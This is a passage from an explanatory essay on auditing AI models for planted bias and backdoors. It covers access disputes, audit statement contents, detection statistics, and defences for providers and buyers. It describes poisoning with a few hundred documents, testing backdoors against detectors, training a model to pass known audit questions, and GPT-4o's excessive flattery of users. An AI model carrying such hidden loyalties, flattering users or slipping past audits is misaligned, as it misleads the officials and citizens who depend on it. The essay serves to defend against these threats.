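In the lie-detection task, with the most data and full access, the auditing program averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. None of the three tasks involved a backdoor, but this result suggests that a detector trained on one kind of backdoor or hidden bias may not recognise another.

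### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers, partly because questioning can easily miss a backdoor. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. Questioning the model can only produce more examples in which it doesn't. The evidence that it doesn't pander would be much stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was answering. But a capable model's activations probably reflect what users say about themselves, so few models would pass this test, and failing it wouldn't show that the model panders.

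Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. They note that querying works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and measures how the system would behave in practice. But it measures this only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else. An auditor can be sure of that when running downloaded weights, but has to trust the company when testing an online service.

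The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the dispute over these models is mostly about what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. These records are also the most likely to show whether the developer planted a bias.

Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could leak trade secrets or a closed model's weights, which others could then misuse. Casper and colleagues think safeguards could reduce this risk to near the level companies already accept from their own staff. An auditor could run analyses remotely on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or develop the analyses on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Auditors could also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial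 auditors. But remote access needs more research, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements.

The companies' concerns also affect what auditors can publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. In an audit for hidden bias, a list of training sources may be both a trade secret and the best available evidence.

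Evaluators also depend on companies inviting them back. METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, first planned to spend two days there. They ended up spending six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they reported gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

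### What an audit statement should contain

"No bias found" means little unless the reader knows what the auditor tried. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form that covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed their work. It also examines 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. Only seven specified the auditors' access and resources, and only three covered how the company selected auditors, conflicts of interest or the contract. None gave criteria for when the results would go out of date.

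Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop holding. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so an audit statement should list what the auditor took on trust.

A statement might look like this for a model that the town council in the Harbour and Orchard example wants to use. All the details are invented.

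| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and software settings |
| Access | Weights and original base model, but no training data, for ten working days |
| Conditions tested | English only, on 50 local topics, with ten named politicians under five conditions each |
| Smallest detectable slant | 4 percentage points overall and 28 points on any one topic, from 2,500 answers per party |
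| Rarest detectable payload | One request in 10,000, from 30,000 random requests |
| Findings | No significant slant, and two odd answers that the auditor couldn't explain |
| Taken on trust | The developer's description of its training data |
| Independence | The council paid, and the developer could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as anyone changes a hashed file, adds tools or uses the model in another language |

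The slant figures come from rearranging the sample-size formula used earlier. Around the 50% mark, with n answers per party, the smallest reliably detectable difference is

d ≈ √(16 × 0.25 / n) = 2/√n

With 2,500 answers per party, the smallest difference the audit can reliably detect (d) is 0.04, or 4 points. If those answers are spread evenly over 50 topics, each topic has only 50 per party, and d rises to 0.28, or 28 points. A statement that gave only the overall figure would hide how little the audit could show about a single topic, such as the sale of the port. The figure for rare payloads comes from the 3/n rule at 95% confidence, where n is 30,000.

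These calculations assume that the judge recognises a slanted answer. With an open-weight model, the auditor can test this assumption. A colleague trains slants of different strengths into some copies of the model, and the auditor then audits all the copies without knowing which are slanted. If the auditor finds 12 of 20 slanted copies, the council learns far more than it would from a formula, but only about the kinds of bias that the colleague thought to plant.

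### What providers can do

Since a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor, a provider should record where each document came from and keep a copy of the text as collected. If a bias appears later, the provider can look for everything else from the same source. Providers should read data from contractors most closely, because fine-tuning sets are small enough to check in full. To test a suspect batch, a provider should train a small model on it together with clean examples of the same task, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, training on the poisoned batch alone had little effect.

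Insiders and intruders can change the weights directly. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft warns that an attacker could do this through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are at risk as well as those it downloads. Providers can require two people to approve any change to the data or weights, and they can keep logs that their engineers can't edit.

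Signed releases protect buyers against copies altered after release. Providers can also publish the base checkpoint, the weights from before assistant training, to help outsiders work out where a slant came from. If the base model continues texts about both parties in a similar tone but the finished assistant favours one, the provider's later training is the likely cause. The comparison is rough because a base model completes text and doesn't answer questions as an assistant does.

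A provider also has a strong reason to invite auditors before releasing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. In their later paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing such models in stages, starting with partial access, so that the developer can change its plans if problems appear.

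ITPro quotes Microsoft's advice that public sites hosting models should scan every upload and state clearly that "passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior."

### What buyers can do

A provider's published scores come from its own prompts, languages and settings, all of which can affect how slanted a model's answers are. The council could take several hundred real requests from the past year, remove personal details and make a second version of each with the party names swapped. It should run both versions with its own system prompt and documents, in every language its residents use, and repeat the test after each update. It should also include subjects on which somebody would profit from a slant, such as the port and the larger council contracts.

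Comparing answers from unrelated models can catch omissions, which are hard to notice in a single answer. If one model's briefing on the Orchard leader leaves out a scandal that two others mention, a reader has a reason to look into it. The models should have different developers and base models, because a model trained on another's answers can inherit its preferences. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since even unrelated models learn from much of the same web text. Comparing answers also takes staff time. If the council sent 1,000 requests a month to two models and they disagreed on 5%, staff would have 50 pairs of answers to check.

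For some decisions, the buyer can hide the information that would trigger the bias. If the council replaces bidders' names with letters before asking a model to compare their offers, a model biased towards the Orchard leader's brother's firm is less likely to favour it. The model might still recognise the firm from its past projects or writing style. Hiding names also doesn't help when the trigger is the subject itself, such as the sale of the port, because the question has to mention it.

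Agents need limits on what they can do as well as checks on what they write. Help Net Security lists Microsoft's recommendations:

- give an agent only the permissions it needs
- run any code it writes in an isolated environment
- restrict the outside addresses it can contact
- require a person to approve high-impact actions

These limits work even if nobody has found the trigger. An agent with a hidden command to download an attacker's program can't download it if the network blocks the address. The limits offer much less protection against slanted advice, because the advice itself does the harm and a busy official may approve it. For important decisions, the official should also read some of the original documents.

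### Do open weights make hidden bias more or less of a problem?

Critics of open-weight models can point out that anyone can alter one and pass it on. Casper and colleagues add that users can switch off any separate safety filter, and that the developer can't monitor how people use the copies. An attacker who has the weights can also test a backdoor against known detectors before releasing the altered model.

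Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model nearly as advanced as the best. CrowdStrike, for example, could run R1 without DeepSeek's own filters. The developer of a closed model can give auditors similar access, but it chooses the auditors and can withdraw that access.

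A downloaded file also stays the same unless someone changes it, so an audit statement tied to its hash still applies to the buyer's copy. An online provider can replace its model overnight or give different customers different versions, and customers have no hash to check.

Open weights make it easier for republishers to tamper with a model, but they also make the developer's own bias easier to investigate. A buyer can avoid most of the added tampering risk by checking the developer's signature on the file. Without that check, an unknown copy from a public site may well be a worse choice than a closed service. Auditors who have only the weights may still miss a secret loyalty, and Casper and colleagues call for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well.

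### Has the publicity outrun the evidence?

Much of the alarm about backdoors comes from demonstrations such as Microsoft's Lazarus, not from known attacks. Exabeam's Kevin Kirkwood told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", but agreed that the research "warrants preparation". Researchers also get more attention for a successful attack than for a failed one.

The lack of confirmed cases is informative only if somebody would probably have noticed a planted bias. Suppose investigators find and confirm one planted bias in ten. If five widely used models each had one, the chance of no confirmed case would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If 50 did, the chance would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Under that assumption, the lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence against widespread planting but very weak evidence against a handful of cases.

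A small buyer should therefore start with measures that are cheap or useful for other reasons. Checking a signature takes minutes, and limits on agents also protect against ordinary mistakes. Testing a model in the buyer's own languages and on its own subjects can reveal slants that researchers have already measured in popular models. A search across hundreds of politicians, at the $200,000 estimated earlier, is hard to justify for a town council. It makes more sense for a national election authority, or for a government about to give one model to all its departments.
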